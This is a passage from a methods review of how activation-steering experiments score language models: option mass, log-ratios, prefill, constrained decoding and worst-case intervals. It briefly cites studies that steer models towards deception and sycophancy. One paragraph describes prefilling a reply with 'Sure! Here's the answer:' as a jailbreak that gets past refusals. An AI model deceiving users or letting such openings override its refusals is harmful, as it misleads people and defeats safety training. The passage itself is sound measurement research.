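Guo and colleagues used 240 passages to measure how well the forecasts predicted whether the reader was right. Their measure was AUC, the probability that a passage the reader got right receives a higher forecast than one the reader got wrong, which is 0.5 at chance. The three Qwen3 models averaged 0.493 (95% interval 0.439 to 0.546). Beginning the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the median option mass above 0.9999 and the AUC to 0.615. The gain of 0.122 has an interval of 0.045 to 0.199,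 so it is probably real but could be small.

Their other experiment, which had a different result, tested P(True), a confidence score in the software library lm-polygraph. The prompt shows a model a question and the model's own answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The library reads the log-probability of "True" at the start of the reply. On MMLU, the models usually began their replies with an answer letter for the quoted question. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they usually began with "(A" or "(B". The median combined probability of "True" and "False" was at most 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ on MMLU and 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ on TriviaQA.

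The library's score separated the models' right answers from their wrong ones no better than chance, with average AUCs of 0.503 and 0.473. But the renormalised share of "True" against "False" reached 0.660 on MMLU and 0.860 on TriviaQA. Starting the reply with "The possible answer is (" and comparing A with B gave similar results, 0.632 and 0.868.

The library's score is the log of the option mass, M, plus the log of the share, and renormalising removes the first term. This helped for Qwen3 4B on MMLU because M tended to be lower when the model's answer was right. The share alone had an AUC of 0.674, and adding log M reduced it to 0.423. For Llama 3 8B, M tended to be higher for right answers, and the library's score did slightly better than the share, at 0.659 against 0.618. So the raw probability of an answer is not always a safer score than the share.

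| Task | Model | Median option mass | AUC, renormalised | AUC, after prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Qwen3 4B | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.496 | 0.628 |
| Forecast | Qwen3 8B | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.486 | 0.644 |
| Forecast | Qwen3 14B | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.496 | 0.574 |
| P(True), MMLU | Qwen3 4B | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.674 | 0.610 |
| P(True), MMLU | Qwen3 8B | 3.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.592 | 0.617 |
| P(True), MMLU | Qwen3 14B | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.715 | 0.669 |
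| P(True), TriviaQA | Qwen3 4B | 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.859 | 0.884 |
| P(True), TriviaQA | Qwen3 8B | 7.4 × 10⁻¹² | 0.868 | 0.865 |
| P(True), TriviaQA | Qwen3 14B | 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.852 | 0.853 |

No cut-off on option mass would separate the useful scores from the useless ones. Qwen3 14B's forecasts ranked at chance with a median mass of 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, while Qwen3 4B's P(True) share on TriviaQA reached 0.859 with a mass more than two thousand times lower. A minimum mass of 0.10 would have rejected all nine renormalised scores, six of which were informative.

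High option mass doesn't make a score valid either. Deleting the quoted instruction raised the forecasts' median mass above 0.9998, as the prefill did, but the average AUC for the Qwen3 models was only 0.565. Even after the prefill, the forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 from always forecasting 0.5. Low option mass is a good reason to suspect a score, but the only way to find out whether the score works is to compare it with what it is meant to predict.

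Generated text must meet this requirement too. Guo and colleagues also let the models finish their replies and recorded the forecasts they wrote. Qwen3 14B wrote 70 for 232 of the 240 passages. Across the three Qwen3 models and Llama 3 8B, the written forecasts had an average AUC of 0.536, compared with 0.613 for the scores after the prefill. Although the written forecast is the model's actual output, it carried less information about the reader than the probabilities did.

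### Whether the ratio stays the same when the model answers

Guo and colleagues' results also bear on the assumption that making a model answer would leave its preferences unchanged. When the models acted as readers, the researchers scored the letters with and without a leading space. The models were about to write a letter without a space. In one test with Qwen3 4B, the spaced letters had median masses below 10⁻¹¹ and the plain letters had almost all the probability, yet both versions picked the same option on 96% of passages. On the notes they wrote themselves, the three Qwen3 models showed 96% to 98% agreement between the two versions. This strongly supports the assumption, although it shows only that the preferred option stayed the same, not that the log-ratio did.

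For the forecasts, by contrast, the most probable number was the same before and after the prefill on only 5% to 13% of passages. Before the prefill, 10 was the most probable number on 187 to 236 of the 240 passages, almost regardless of the note or the question. That ranking was therefore not a weaker version of the forecast the models gave when made to answer.

One plausible explanation is that the readers were already choosing among the right answers and only the spelling was wrong, whereas the forecasters were still answering a different question. P(True) on MMLU is a counterexample, because most replies there would also have begun with an answer to the quoted question, yet the share of "True" worked about as well as the score after a prefill. The explanation may be partly right, but it isn't reliable enough to replace a test.

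Steering adds a complication that these experiments don't cover. A steering vector changes the activations from which the model computes the answers' logits, so it could both move probability off the answers and disrupt the comparison between them. A steered model that opens with "Absolutely" may still have a usable preference between A and B, but there is less reason to expect one if the model has started writing about an unrelated topic such as weddings.

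### Whether relative support is what the experiment asks about

A log-ratio is suitable when researchers are testing only whether a direction in the activations represents a concept, or where in the network it acts. But steering papers often also make claims about what the model will do, and the relative probability of two answers is only part of the evidence for those claims.

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) is a hard case. Shi steered Qwen2.5 7B on questions that ask whether an action is acceptable, given either a social rule or the action's consequences. The score is the log of the total probability of "Acceptable", "Yes" and their lower-case forms, minus the log of the total for "Unacceptable", "No" and their lower-case forms. Shi prefers this to a difference in probabilities because P(Acceptable) is below 0.1 on 59% of examples, where even a large change in logits barely changes the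 probability.

The low probability of "Acceptable" doesn't show that option mass was low. If the acceptable words have a probability of 0.05 and the unacceptable words have 0.94, the option mass is 0.99 and the model is clearly answering no. If the probabilities are 0.0005 and 0.0094, the log-ratio is still −2.9, but the option mass is about 0.01. Shi describes the output distribution as near-binary, which fits the high-mass case better. In that case, the log-ratio is a reasonable measure of how close the model is to changing its answer, even though the probability of "Acceptable" is low.

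The results still show that the log-ratio can shift with little change in behaviour. At the main steering strength, the average log-ratio moved by between 0.6 and 2.9, depending on the type of question. Accuracy rose only from 61.3% to 65.0%, or nine more correct answers out of 240. Eight of the nine came from one group of 60 questions, where the consequences made the action acceptable. Random vectors also moved the log-ratio. At a somewhat lower strength, two of them moved it by 0.8 and 0.6 on average, ignoring sign, compared with 1.7 for Shi's vector, which had the same length.

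Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes, and compared an answer-token score with the model's behaviour in conversation. For the token score, the model read a transcript without the behaviour and answered whether the behaviour was present. They steered only the transcript's tokens and measured P(YES) − P(NO), rescaled so that 0 means no change and 1 means the average score for transcripts with the behaviour. For the conversation score, they steered the model while it wrote replies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the behaviour from 1 to 10.

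On high-stakes examples similar to the training data, the two measures agreed. Increasing the strength from 0 to 2 raised the average rating from 4.1 to 7.5. On real conversations from a different dataset, the same kind of vector raised the token score by 0.72 at strength 1 and 1.34 at strength 2, but the rating rose only from 1.7 to 2.4. Results for deception were similar on role-playing scenarios, where the token score rose by up to 0.35 while the rating stayed within 1.3 points of its starting value of 6.7.

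For sycophancy, the measures moved in opposite directions. On arithmetic questions, one vector at a strength of 1 lowered the token score by 0.92 but raised the sycophancy rating from about 1 to 9.4. The replies' coherence rating fell to 4.2 out of 10, so part of that increase may come from damaged text that the rater mistook for agreement.

These results are weaker evidence against the log-ratio than they appear. Judging a transcript is a different task from replying to a user, and Bajwa and Poesio steered different tokens in each. They averaged only 24 replies per setting and did not check the ratings against human ratings. Their token score is also a difference in probabilities, like the one in *Beyond Patching*, so it depends on option mass. Suppose the model gives YES 0.05 and NO 0.90 on transcripts without the behaviour, and YES minus NO is +0.35 on transcripts with it. Halving both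 probabilities would raise the rescaled score by 0.35 with no change in preference, and losing all the option mass would raise it by 0.71. Drift alone could produce the rise of 1.34 only if the model tended to answer NO even when the behaviour was present.

Even so, the evidence agrees with the open-text failure Pres and colleagues found with their corrigibility vector. A change in answer probabilities can be real and repeatable without a matching change in conversation. Steering may also widen this gap. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that first-token choices and written answers diverge more as models get worse at following instructions. If strong steering weakens instruction-following, the log-ratio will be least reliable at the strengths where it tends to be largest.

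## How to detect that a steered model has left the answer format

Researchers who can see a model's full output probabilities can check for off-format drift at almost no extra cost, because the pass that gives the log-ratio also gives the option mass M. A check over a range of steering strengths could go as follows:

1. Run every question without steering, then at each strength, with several strengths between zero and the largest.
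2. For each question and strength, save the log-ratio, M, the unrestricted top token and the ten most probable tokens that are not permitted answers.
3. Let the model write about 20 tokens, always taking the most probable one (a greedy continuation), and save the text.
4. Plot M beside the log-ratio. Show the median and the 10th percentile of M as well as the mean, and the number of questions with M below 0.5.
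5. Repeat the steps with several random vectors of the same length as the steering vector, added at the same layer.

### What each check catches and misses

A model's ordinary habits are easy to mistake for drift if there is no unsteered run to compare against. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) steered Qwen3.5 on factual questions and counted a reply as invalid if, for example, the model began a block of reasoning and didn't finish it within 384 tokens. The steered run had 108 invalid replies, which would look like damage from steering on their own, but the unsteered run had 124.

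Intermediate strengths matter because Taimeskhanov and colleagues predict that the probability of most tokens rises and then falls as steering gets stronger. In the worked example, testing only strengths of 0 and 1.5 would give 0.60 and 0.55 for P(A) and miss the peak between them. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found a similar curve in real models. The effect of steering towards a concept peaked at low to intermediate strengths, then declined as stronger steering degraded the output. They also recommend setting the strength as a fraction of the activation's length. Across the Qwen3 models they tested, the unscaled steering vector was between 0.12 and 0.27 times as long as the activation, so the same nominal strength changed the activation much more in some models than in others.

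M and the unrestricted top token usually agree about whether a model is in format. Guo and colleagues compared two tests on 1,024 readings from eight unsteered models. One test counted a reading as in format if M was at least 0.5, and the other did so if the top token was an option. The tests disagreed on 13 readings. In 11 of these, an option ranked first but the options together had less than half the probability. In the other two, the options had more than half but another token ranked first. All 13 came from two combinations of model and prompt, with median M of 0.39 and 0.53, while most other combinations had medians close to 0 or 1. Steering often moves M through the middle of its range, so disagreements are probably more common in steering experiments.

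If n permitted answers have a total probability of M, the most probable one has at least M/n, and no other token can exceed 1 − M. An answer therefore ranks first whenever M is above n/(n + 1), which is 0.67 for two answers and 0.80 for four. Below that level, the top token depends on how the remaining probability is spread. If one token has all of it, as in the worked example, it can overtake A while M is still 0.53. If thousands of tokens share it, A can rank first at a very low M. Guo and colleagues saw a mild version of this in Falcon 7B after an answer prefill. An option ranked first on all 64 questions, but the top option's probability never exceeded 0.32, and about 47% of the probability was on tokens that were not options.

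The most probable tokens outside the permitted set show where the probability went. Words such as "Absolutely" suggest that the scorer's list is too short, "I" or "Sorry" suggests a refusal, and a blank space suggests a fault in the prompt. Falcon's chat template, for example, left out the space before the reply. Before the prefill, its top token was therefore a space on 35 of the 64 questions and a line break on the other 29, and the median M was about 0.0001. After the space was added, an option ranked first on 63 questions.

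Greedy continuations show what the model writes after the first token. For example, Guo and colleagues' Qwen3 models first answered a quoted question, then gave the requested forecast within 16 tokens on 61 to 63 of the 64 questions. Continuations can also reveal nonsense after a valid letter, which M does not measure. This matters most at high strengths, where Becker and colleagues often got incoherent text. But a greedy continuation is only one possible reply. If A has a probability of 0.30 and no other token has more than 0.05, the continuation begins with A even though 70% of sampled replies would not. Sampling a few replies per question at the strengths of most interest shows what else the model writes.

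The mean of M can hide questions on which the model has left the format. A mean of 0.90 could come from 0.90 on every question, or from 1.00 on nine questions and 0 on the tenth. The median alone can hide them too. After the same prefill, Mistral 7B had a median M of 0.99, but M was below 0.5 on 7 of the 64 questions, and its lowest value was 0.002.

When a steered model has left the answer format, random vectors of the same length as the steering vector help to show whether the cause is the steering direction or any disturbance of that size. If the random vectors lower M as much as the steering vector does, the drift probably comes from the size of the disturbance. If they don't change M, the drift is specific to the steering direction, which may, for example, encode a tendency to refuse.

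This control can also expose a problem when M is high. In *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026) steered three models that answer Yes or No when asked whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. They recorded M for each vector and compared each vector with 20 random ones. One model, CheXOne, kept at least 0.999 of the probability on Yes and No under all three steering vectors. But at the standard decision threshold, its F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) fell within or near the range of the random vectors, so there was little evidence that the content of the steering vectors mattered.

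Five random vectors may be enough to estimate an average effect. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, one standardised effect ranged only from 4.84 to 5.06 depending on which of five random vectors the researchers subtracted. Farina and colleagues described the range of effects random vectors can have, which takes more than five.

### Published thresholds

Several studies set a minimum for M, and their minimums differ by a factor of thousands. The worked example starts with M at 0.98, and the last column gives the steering strength at which it would first break each rule.

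| Rule | Used by | Strength at which the example breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| M no more than 0.02 below its unsteered value | Davaripour | 0.30 |
| Coverage of at least 0.90 | Montero-Porras and colleagues | 0.73 |
| M of at least 0.5 | Guo and colleagues, Davaripour | 1.75 |
| M of at least 0.10 | *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* | 2.82 |
| M of at least 0.0001 | *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* | 6.3 |

The 0.90 rule comes from *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026), a study of how suggested values affect models' choices in economic games. Coverage there means the probability of valid answers among the five most probable tokens, so M can be higher than coverage. Guo and colleagues apply their own rule to the median across questions and call any median below the threshold collapse.

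All of these thresholds are conventions. Below 0.5, most replies begin with something other than a valid answer, but the log-ratio does not behave differently there. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* uses 0.10 because below it the valid answers describe only a small minority of the model's behaviour, and 0.0001 because below that the shares are "numerically meaningless". The second reason is too strong, since the difference between two logits is no harder to calculate when both answers are unlikely, and Guo and colleagues found the share of "True" informative at far smaller probability masses.

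The limit of 0.02 has a different weakness, because its severity depends on the model's starting probability of an on-format reply. A fall from 0.98 to 0.96 doubles the probability of an off-format reply, while a fall from 0.52 to 0.50 barely changes it.

A floor on M can also exclude useful results. Without steering, the radiology model NV-Reason gave Yes and No very little probability. Steering with a vector built from X-ray images raised M to 0.25 and F1 from 0.77 to 0.87, using decision thresholds chosen on separate images. A floor of 0.5 would exclude this result. Farina and colleagues keep it as evidence of how the model ranks X-rays when scored on two tokens, but not as evidence that it would naturally answer Yes or No. This seems the right way to use a result with low M. Choosing a floor before the experiment and reporting the main result under two or three others would show whether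 the conclusion depends on that choice.

### Errors in counting the answers

A measured fall in M is evidence of drift only if the calculation includes the right tokens. Whether the scored letter includes a leading space affects M, and it can also affect accuracy and model rankings. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that making the space part of the answer token, instead of leaving it at the end of the prompt, raised MMLU accuracy in every model tested and changed the best model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B. Davaripour and *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* avoid the choice by adding the probabilities of the letter with and without the space.

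Answers that are words also vary in capitalisation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studies how networks compensate for disabled parts. It pools five forms of "true" and five of "false": the lower-case and capitalised words, each with and without a leading space, and the all-capitals word with a leading space. It drops any form that isn't a single token in a model's vocabulary, then compares the average logits of the two pools. It uses logits rather than probabilities so that the measure doesn't depend on the rest of the vocabulary.

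Averaging logits suits that purpose, but it gives a form that the model almost never uses as much weight as the most probable form. Suppose "True" has a probability of 0.60 and "TRUE" has 0.0001, while "False" has 0.10 and "FALSE" has 0.01. Adding the probabilities favours true by more than 5 to 1, a log-ratio of 1.70. Averaging the logits gives −1.41, which favours false. The average also doesn't measure M, the total probability of the four forms, which is 0.71 here. Researchers can use the same pools to measure drift if they add the probabilities instead.

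Different answers can also begin with the same token. Guo and colleagues checked the vocabularies of eleven models. With a leading space, "(A)" and "(B)" began with the same token in every model, while lower-case "yes" and "no" began with different tokens in every model. In one test with ratings from 1 to 5, adding a space before each rating raised M in Qwen3 4B from 0.00001 to 0.994, but only because the scorer was now reading the same space token for all five ratings. Despite the high M, the scores gave no information about which rating the model preferred.

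Counting a shared token once per answer inflates the total probability. In another test, this mistake gave a total of 4.99, which is impossible for a probability. The error is harder to notice when the total stays below 1. For example, if two answers share a token of probability 0.45, the total would be 0.90 instead of 0.45.

A related problem arises when one answer is the beginning of another, as 1 is of 17. The paper *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* multiplies the probability of each number by the probability that the model stops after it. The same precaution would help with replies that begin with the article "A", which can be mistaken for the answer choice A.

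Encoding an answer by itself, instead of as a continuation of the prompt, can produce the wrong token. Some tokenisers put a marker for the start of a word before any isolated text. Guo and colleagues measured both versions on 16 questions:

| Model and prompt | M, answers encoded alone | M, answers encoded after the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, no prefill | 0.45 | 0.000004 |
| Phi-3 mini, with prefill | 0.00000001 | 0.93 |

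The error made Mistral appear to answer nearly half the time when it almost never did, and made Phi-3 appear to have left the format when it hadn't. A researcher can avoid it by tokenising the prompt with each answer attached, checking that the prompt's tokens haven't changed, and taking the first token after them.

Software settings can cause false alarms too. With its default chat template, Qwen3 0.6B assigns a probability of 0.9997 to a marker that opens a reasoning block and about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ to valid numbers. In the same study, three Gemma 3 models had an M of exactly zero at every setting on one of two machines. The softmax function never gives a token zero probability, so an exact zero across a whole run suggests a numerical fault.

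A good test of the whole calculation is to sample replies and count how many are valid. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* did this with 5,000 replies from one model. The calculated M was 0.150 and the sampled fraction was 0.144, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### When an API returns only the top few tokens

Commercial APIs often return probabilities for only a handful of tokens. M is at least the total probability of the permitted answers among them. Montero-Porras and colleagues received probabilities for five tokens at each position and multiplied the probabilities of successive digits to reconstruct two-digit answers. When coverage was below 0.90, they marked the result as partly observed and excluded it from analyses that needed the full distribution. They did not fill in the missing values.

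Coverage can be low because the model puts probability on tokens that are not answers, or because it spreads probability over more answers than the top-five list can hold. The main games allow any whole number from 0 to 30. If each number were a single token and a model chose evenly among all 31, M would be 1, but the top five would cover only 0.16. With only two permitted answers, low coverage is much better evidence of drift.

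Longer lists of top tokens omit fewer answer labels. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) requested the top 200 tokens from small unsteered models. The list contained every answer label for 98.0% of examples on SST-2, a sentiment test, but for only 78.6% on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options. They report mass coverage above 0.96 on every dataset and conclude that the missing labels had negligible probability.

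A token missing from the returned top-k list can't be more probable than the least probable token in the list, so its probability is at most 1/(k + 1). This limit is about 0.005 for a list of 200 tokens and 0.17 for a list of five. The lowest probability in the list often gives a tighter limit.

Truncation is more of a problem for the log-ratio, which needs the probabilities of both answers. In the worked example, P(B) falls to 0.002 at a strength of 3, and a real API might not return a probability that low. A researcher would then know only that the log-ratio exceeds some value. Dropping such questions would remove those where steering had most reduced the unwanted answer.

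### The worst-case interval

A low M also limits what a researcher can conclude about the model's choices. If nothing is known about the replies that begin with some other token, anywhere from none to all of them might go on to choose A. The share of all replies that choose A must then lie between P(A) and 1 − P(B), an interval whose width is 1 − M.

| Strength | Log-ratio | q(A) | M | Share choosing A | Change from strength 0 |
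|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.60 to 0.62 | – |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.68 to 0.84 | +0.06 to +0.24 |
| 2 | 2.46 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.34 to 0.97 | −0.28 to +0.37 |
| 3 | 3.46 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.07 to 1.00 | −0.55 to +0.40 |

At a strength of 1, steering has made the model choose A more often, whatever the other replies contain. At a strength of 2, the probabilities no longer show even the direction of the effect, although the log-ratio has risen by the same amount again. The interval widens as M falls, so no threshold is needed. For a whole test set, the limits are the averages of P(A) and of 1 − P(B) over all questions, including those with low M.

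Economists developed this approach, called partial identification, for surveys with missing answers. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020), a standard review, begins with a study by Charles Manski of people who were homeless at a first interview. Six months later, researchers could find only some of them to ask whether they had a home. The worst-case lower limit on the share with a home assumes that none of the missing people had one, and the upper limit assumes that all of them did. If M is the fraction found and q is the share of those found who had a home, the limits are M × q and M × q + (1 − M). For a steered model with two permitted answers, these equal P(A) and 1 − P(B).

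Treating the renormalised share as the model's overall rate of choosing A assumes that the missing replies would choose A as often as the observed ones. Statisticians call this assumption missing at random. Molinari points out that the observed data can't refute it and that it may well fail. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) recommends starting from the interval computed without assumptions and then adding assumptions the researcher can defend. Adding more questions to the test would reduce sampling error but wouldn't narrow the interval.

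Unlike Manski's interviewers, steering researchers can generate the missing replies and read them. Suppose a sample at a strength of 2 suggests that between 20% and 40% of the replies with other openings eventually choose A. The interval then narrows from 0.34–0.97 to 0.47–0.59, well below the renormalised share of 0.92.

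## Scoring methods that constrain or replace the first-token ratio

When a steered model stops following the answer format, researchers can force it to answer or score something other than its first token. People who use language models to fill in questionnaires face the same choice. The software package *QSTN* (2025) offers three approaches: reading the token probabilities of the answer options, restricting what the model may write, or letting it write freely and classifying the reply.

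### Renormalising and constrained decoding

Constrained decoding sets the logit of every forbidden token to minus infinity before the softmax, so the model can emit only a permitted answer. With two single-token answers, the chance of sampling A is then

exp(z_A) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B)) = q(A)

Sampling a thousand constrained replies gives a noisy estimate of the renormalised share, which a single pass gives exactly. In the worked example at a strength of 3, 97% of constrained replies would be A, although only 7% of free replies would begin with A. The mask makes every constrained reply valid, which helps software that has to parse the replies, but their validity doesn't show that the model would have followed the format without the mask.

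The constrained score q is the right one when a deployed product also restricts the model to A or B, because q is then how often its users would see A.

The equivalence fails for answers longer than one token, because the mask renormalises at each position separately. Suppose the permitted answers are "Very likely" and "Unlikely", where "Unlikely" is a single token. A steered model gives "Very" a probability of 0.50 and "Unlikely" 0.10, but after "Very" it gives "likely" only 0.01. "Very likely" therefore has a probability of 0.005 as a complete answer, which is 5% of the total for the two answers. Constrained decoding returns it 83% of the time, because it picks "Very" at that rate and "likely" is then the only permitted continuation. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) avoids this distortion by generating the answer under constraints and then computing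 its probability in a separate, unconstrained pass.

Restricting the vocabulary does help when a provider returns probabilities for only the top few tokens. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) limits the model to the option tokens so that every option gets a probability. Steering researchers could find q this way when P(B) is too small to appear in the list, but only if the provider reports probabilities calculated after the restriction. Otherwise, they have to estimate q from sampled replies. If an unrestricted run on the same prompt returns P(A), dividing it by q gives M, which in the example is 0.069 / 0.969 = 0.071.

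Researchers still use renormalised scores to choose steering settings. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose layers and strengths for CAA vectors in four models by the average renormalised share, then tested the chosen settings on new questions. The gains on the two sets of questions had a rank correlation of 0.945, which is good evidence that the settings were not overfitted to the first set. The correlation can't rule out drift, because M cancels from both scores.

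### Answer prefill

Answer prefill keeps the first-token score but takes it after an opening that the researcher writes. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) tested it on 14 multiple-choice benchmarks with eight unsteered models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They started each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and then compared the letters' probabilities as usual.

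They also recorded how often the unrestricted top token was a valid option letter. Social IQa, the second test in the table, asks about everyday social situations.

| Model | MMLU, no prefill | MMLU, prefill | Social IQa, no prefill | Social IQa, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 69.6% | 99.9% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 90.9% | 99.4% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 56.5% | 53.9% |
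| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 35.7% | 93.3% |

Prefill usually helped a lot, but Phi-4 still answered off-format on most MMLU questions, and Mistral Nemo did slightly worse on Social IQa with prefill than without it. Starting the reply with "my answer is" therefore does not guarantee a high M, even in an unsteered model.

Prefill also raised accuracy, by an average of 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points depending on the model. When the score compared only the letters, Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly on 63.1% of MMLU questions without prefill, even though a letter was its top token on only 9.5%, and on 68.4% with prefill. Gemma 2 9B rose from 33.9%, not far above chance, to 72.1%. The letters' ranking was therefore nearly as accurate off format as on it in Llama but close to useless off format in Gemma, which agrees with the mixed results from Guo and colleagues' confidence and forecasting tests.

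Instructing the models in the prompt to answer only with one of the options was a less reliable remedy. It helped on some benchmarks, but on the easier half of ARC it lowered accuracy in six of the eight models by 11 to 30 points.

Prefill can also reduce the number of replies in which "A" is an article. Cappelletti and colleagues counted the different tokens that followed a valid first letter and divided that count by the percentage of valid first tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, multiplying their result by that percentage gives about 42 different second tokens without prefill and 5 with it. A letter followed by one of a few tokens, such as a full stop, is more likely to be an answer than the start of a sentence.

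Steering adds a difficulty absent from these experiments, because a prefill changes where the vector acts. Rimsky and colleagues added their vector at every position after the user's prompt, so a ten-token prefill would add ten steered positions that the model can use to predict the answer. If the researcher steers only the last position of the prompt, as Davaripour did, the prefill puts ten unsteered tokens between the vector and the answer. The researcher can also move the vector to the end of the prefill. All three approaches are legitimate, but the same nominal strength is not equivalent across them, so a researcher who adds a prefill has to test the strengths again instead of reusing the old ones.

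A prefill can also hide the effect being measured. The technique began as an attack on safety training, in which an opening such as "Sure! Here's the answer:" gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. A refusal vector, or one that damages instruction-following, could therefore work well in ordinary chat but seem to do nothing after a prefill. The score describes what the model would choose if its reply began with the prefill, but a strongly steered model might never begin that way.

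Researchers can deal with this by measuring M both without the prefill and after it. The first measurement shows how often the steered model answers in the format on its own, and the second shows whether the letters have enough probability at the position where the researcher reads them. If M is 0.07 without the prefill and 0.98 with it, the steered model can still choose between A and B but would rarely do so on its own. If M is low in both places, the prefill has not worked, and a gain in usefulness like the one Guo and colleagues reported is unlikely. The second measurement needs one more pass per question and a few extra tokens.

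### Scoring complete answers

Some answers have no single token that identifies them. A researcher can then append each candidate answer to the prompt, run the model on the result and add up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens:

log P(answer) = Σ log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens) + log p(end | prompt and answer)

The last term is the log-probability of the token that ends the text. It excludes longer replies that begin with the answer, so the sum is the log-probability that the whole reply is exactly that answer.

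In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), Shih, Winnicki and Darve scored answers this way, with the end token included. They steered Qwen2.5 7B to put verbs into the past tense and Llama 3.1 8B to translate English into Spanish. Each prompt gave ten examples with the answers shuffled, which obscured the task, and the steering vector was meant to restore the task. The score was the log-probability of the right answer minus that of another answer from the same task.

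Steering raised this difference by about 2.4 in Qwen and 2.2 in Llama, which multiplies the odds by roughly 11 and 9. But the difference depends only on the probabilities of the two answers, so the score would not change if the vector made both a thousand times less likely and some other word almost certain. This possibility is worth checking because the vectors were 77 and 26 times the length of the typical activation difference between a shuffled prompt and a correct one. In Qwen, a vector of the same length built for a different task raised the past-tense score by even more, about 2.9. Shih and colleagues conclude that Qwen's response was not specific to the task's own vector. The score doesn't measure whether Qwen would have written the past tense under either vector.

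Including the end token in the scored answer creates another problem, because replies such as "A." or "A, because" choose A but don't count towards the probability of exactly "A". If steering makes a model write longer replies, the total probability of the exact answers falls even though the model is still answering. In Shih and colleagues' prompts, which are lists of questions and answers, an answer is probably more naturally followed by a new line than by the end of the text. This effect should mostly cancel in the difference between two answers, but it would make their combined probability look too low.

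Length also affects the score, because every extra token lowers the summed log-probability. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.20 scores higher than a four-token answer whose tokens each have 0.60, since 0.60 to the fourth power is 0.13. Subtracting the unsteered score removes this length penalty only if steering leaves the penalty unchanged. If a strong vector damages the model and lowers every token's log-probability by 0.5, the difference between the two answers' scores moves by 1.5 towards the shorter one, solely because of their lengths.

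Many researchers average over the tokens instead. *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), a benchmark of healthcare questions, ranks answers by the geometric mean of their token probabilities, and *What Does Activation Steering Control?* uses the mean log-probability per token. Averaging removes the shift of 1.5, but it can dilute a real effect. If steering raises the first token's log-probability by 2 and leaves the others unchanged, the average for a four-token answer rises by only 0.5. Researchers also can't add the averages up to get an option mass, because they aren't probabilities of answers. Two four-token answers could each have a geometric mean of 0.60, for example, which would sum to 1.20.

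Capability tests that rank complete answers also ignore any other text the model might write. Raj used HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible ending to a story, as one check that steering had not damaged the models. Raj ranked the listed endings by mean log-likelihood, so a model could pass even if it would write none of them.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* scores complete answers to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The score is the summed token log-probability of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one. Steering continues while the model processes the answer, so a longer answer receives more steering. At matched side effects, the usual mean-difference vector raised the score by between 0.33 and 0.60 in three models. According to the paper, such an increase does not necessarily change which answer the model gives.

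When the only permitted answers are two letters, scoring complete answers adds little apart from the end token. It is more useful when answers are phrases or share their first token. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025), which compares evaluation methods, explains that this scoring takes one pass per candidate, while generating text takes one step per token. A first check that needs less compute is to add up the probabilities of the answers' first tokens, counting shared tokens once. This sum is an upper limit on the total probability of the complete answers, so if it is tiny, that total must be too.

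### Generating replies and classifying them

The most direct way to learn what a steered model writes is to generate replies at each steering strength, sort them into the permitted answers and a category for everything else, and report the size of each category.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* follows this procedure on 4,000 factual questions. The prompt allows "I don't know", and each model writes up to 24 tokens. A set of rules then labels the first line as correct, wrong or an abstention. When Qwen3.5 opens a block of reasoning instead of answering, the limit rises to 384 tokens, and replies with unfinished reasoning go into a fourth category, invalid.

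Without steering, 121 of Qwen's 4,000 greedy answers (3%) were invalid, compared with 187 of its 20,000 sampled answers (0.9%) to the same questions. Llama and Gemma had no invalid answers. The rate therefore depends on the decoding method as well as the model, so steered and unsteered runs need the same settings.

The totals can hide changes on individual questions. Steering towards "unknown" slightly lowered Qwen's number of invalid answers, to 108. But 17 of those were on questions from a group of 123 whose answers in the original run were all valid, though wrong and inconsistent. At least 30 other questions must have changed from invalid to valid. The abstention rate in the group of 123 rose by 30 percentage points, and would have risen by 44 if the 17 invalid replies had all been abstentions. Keeping "invalid" as a separate category makes it possible to calculate this range.

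### When first tokens and text disagree

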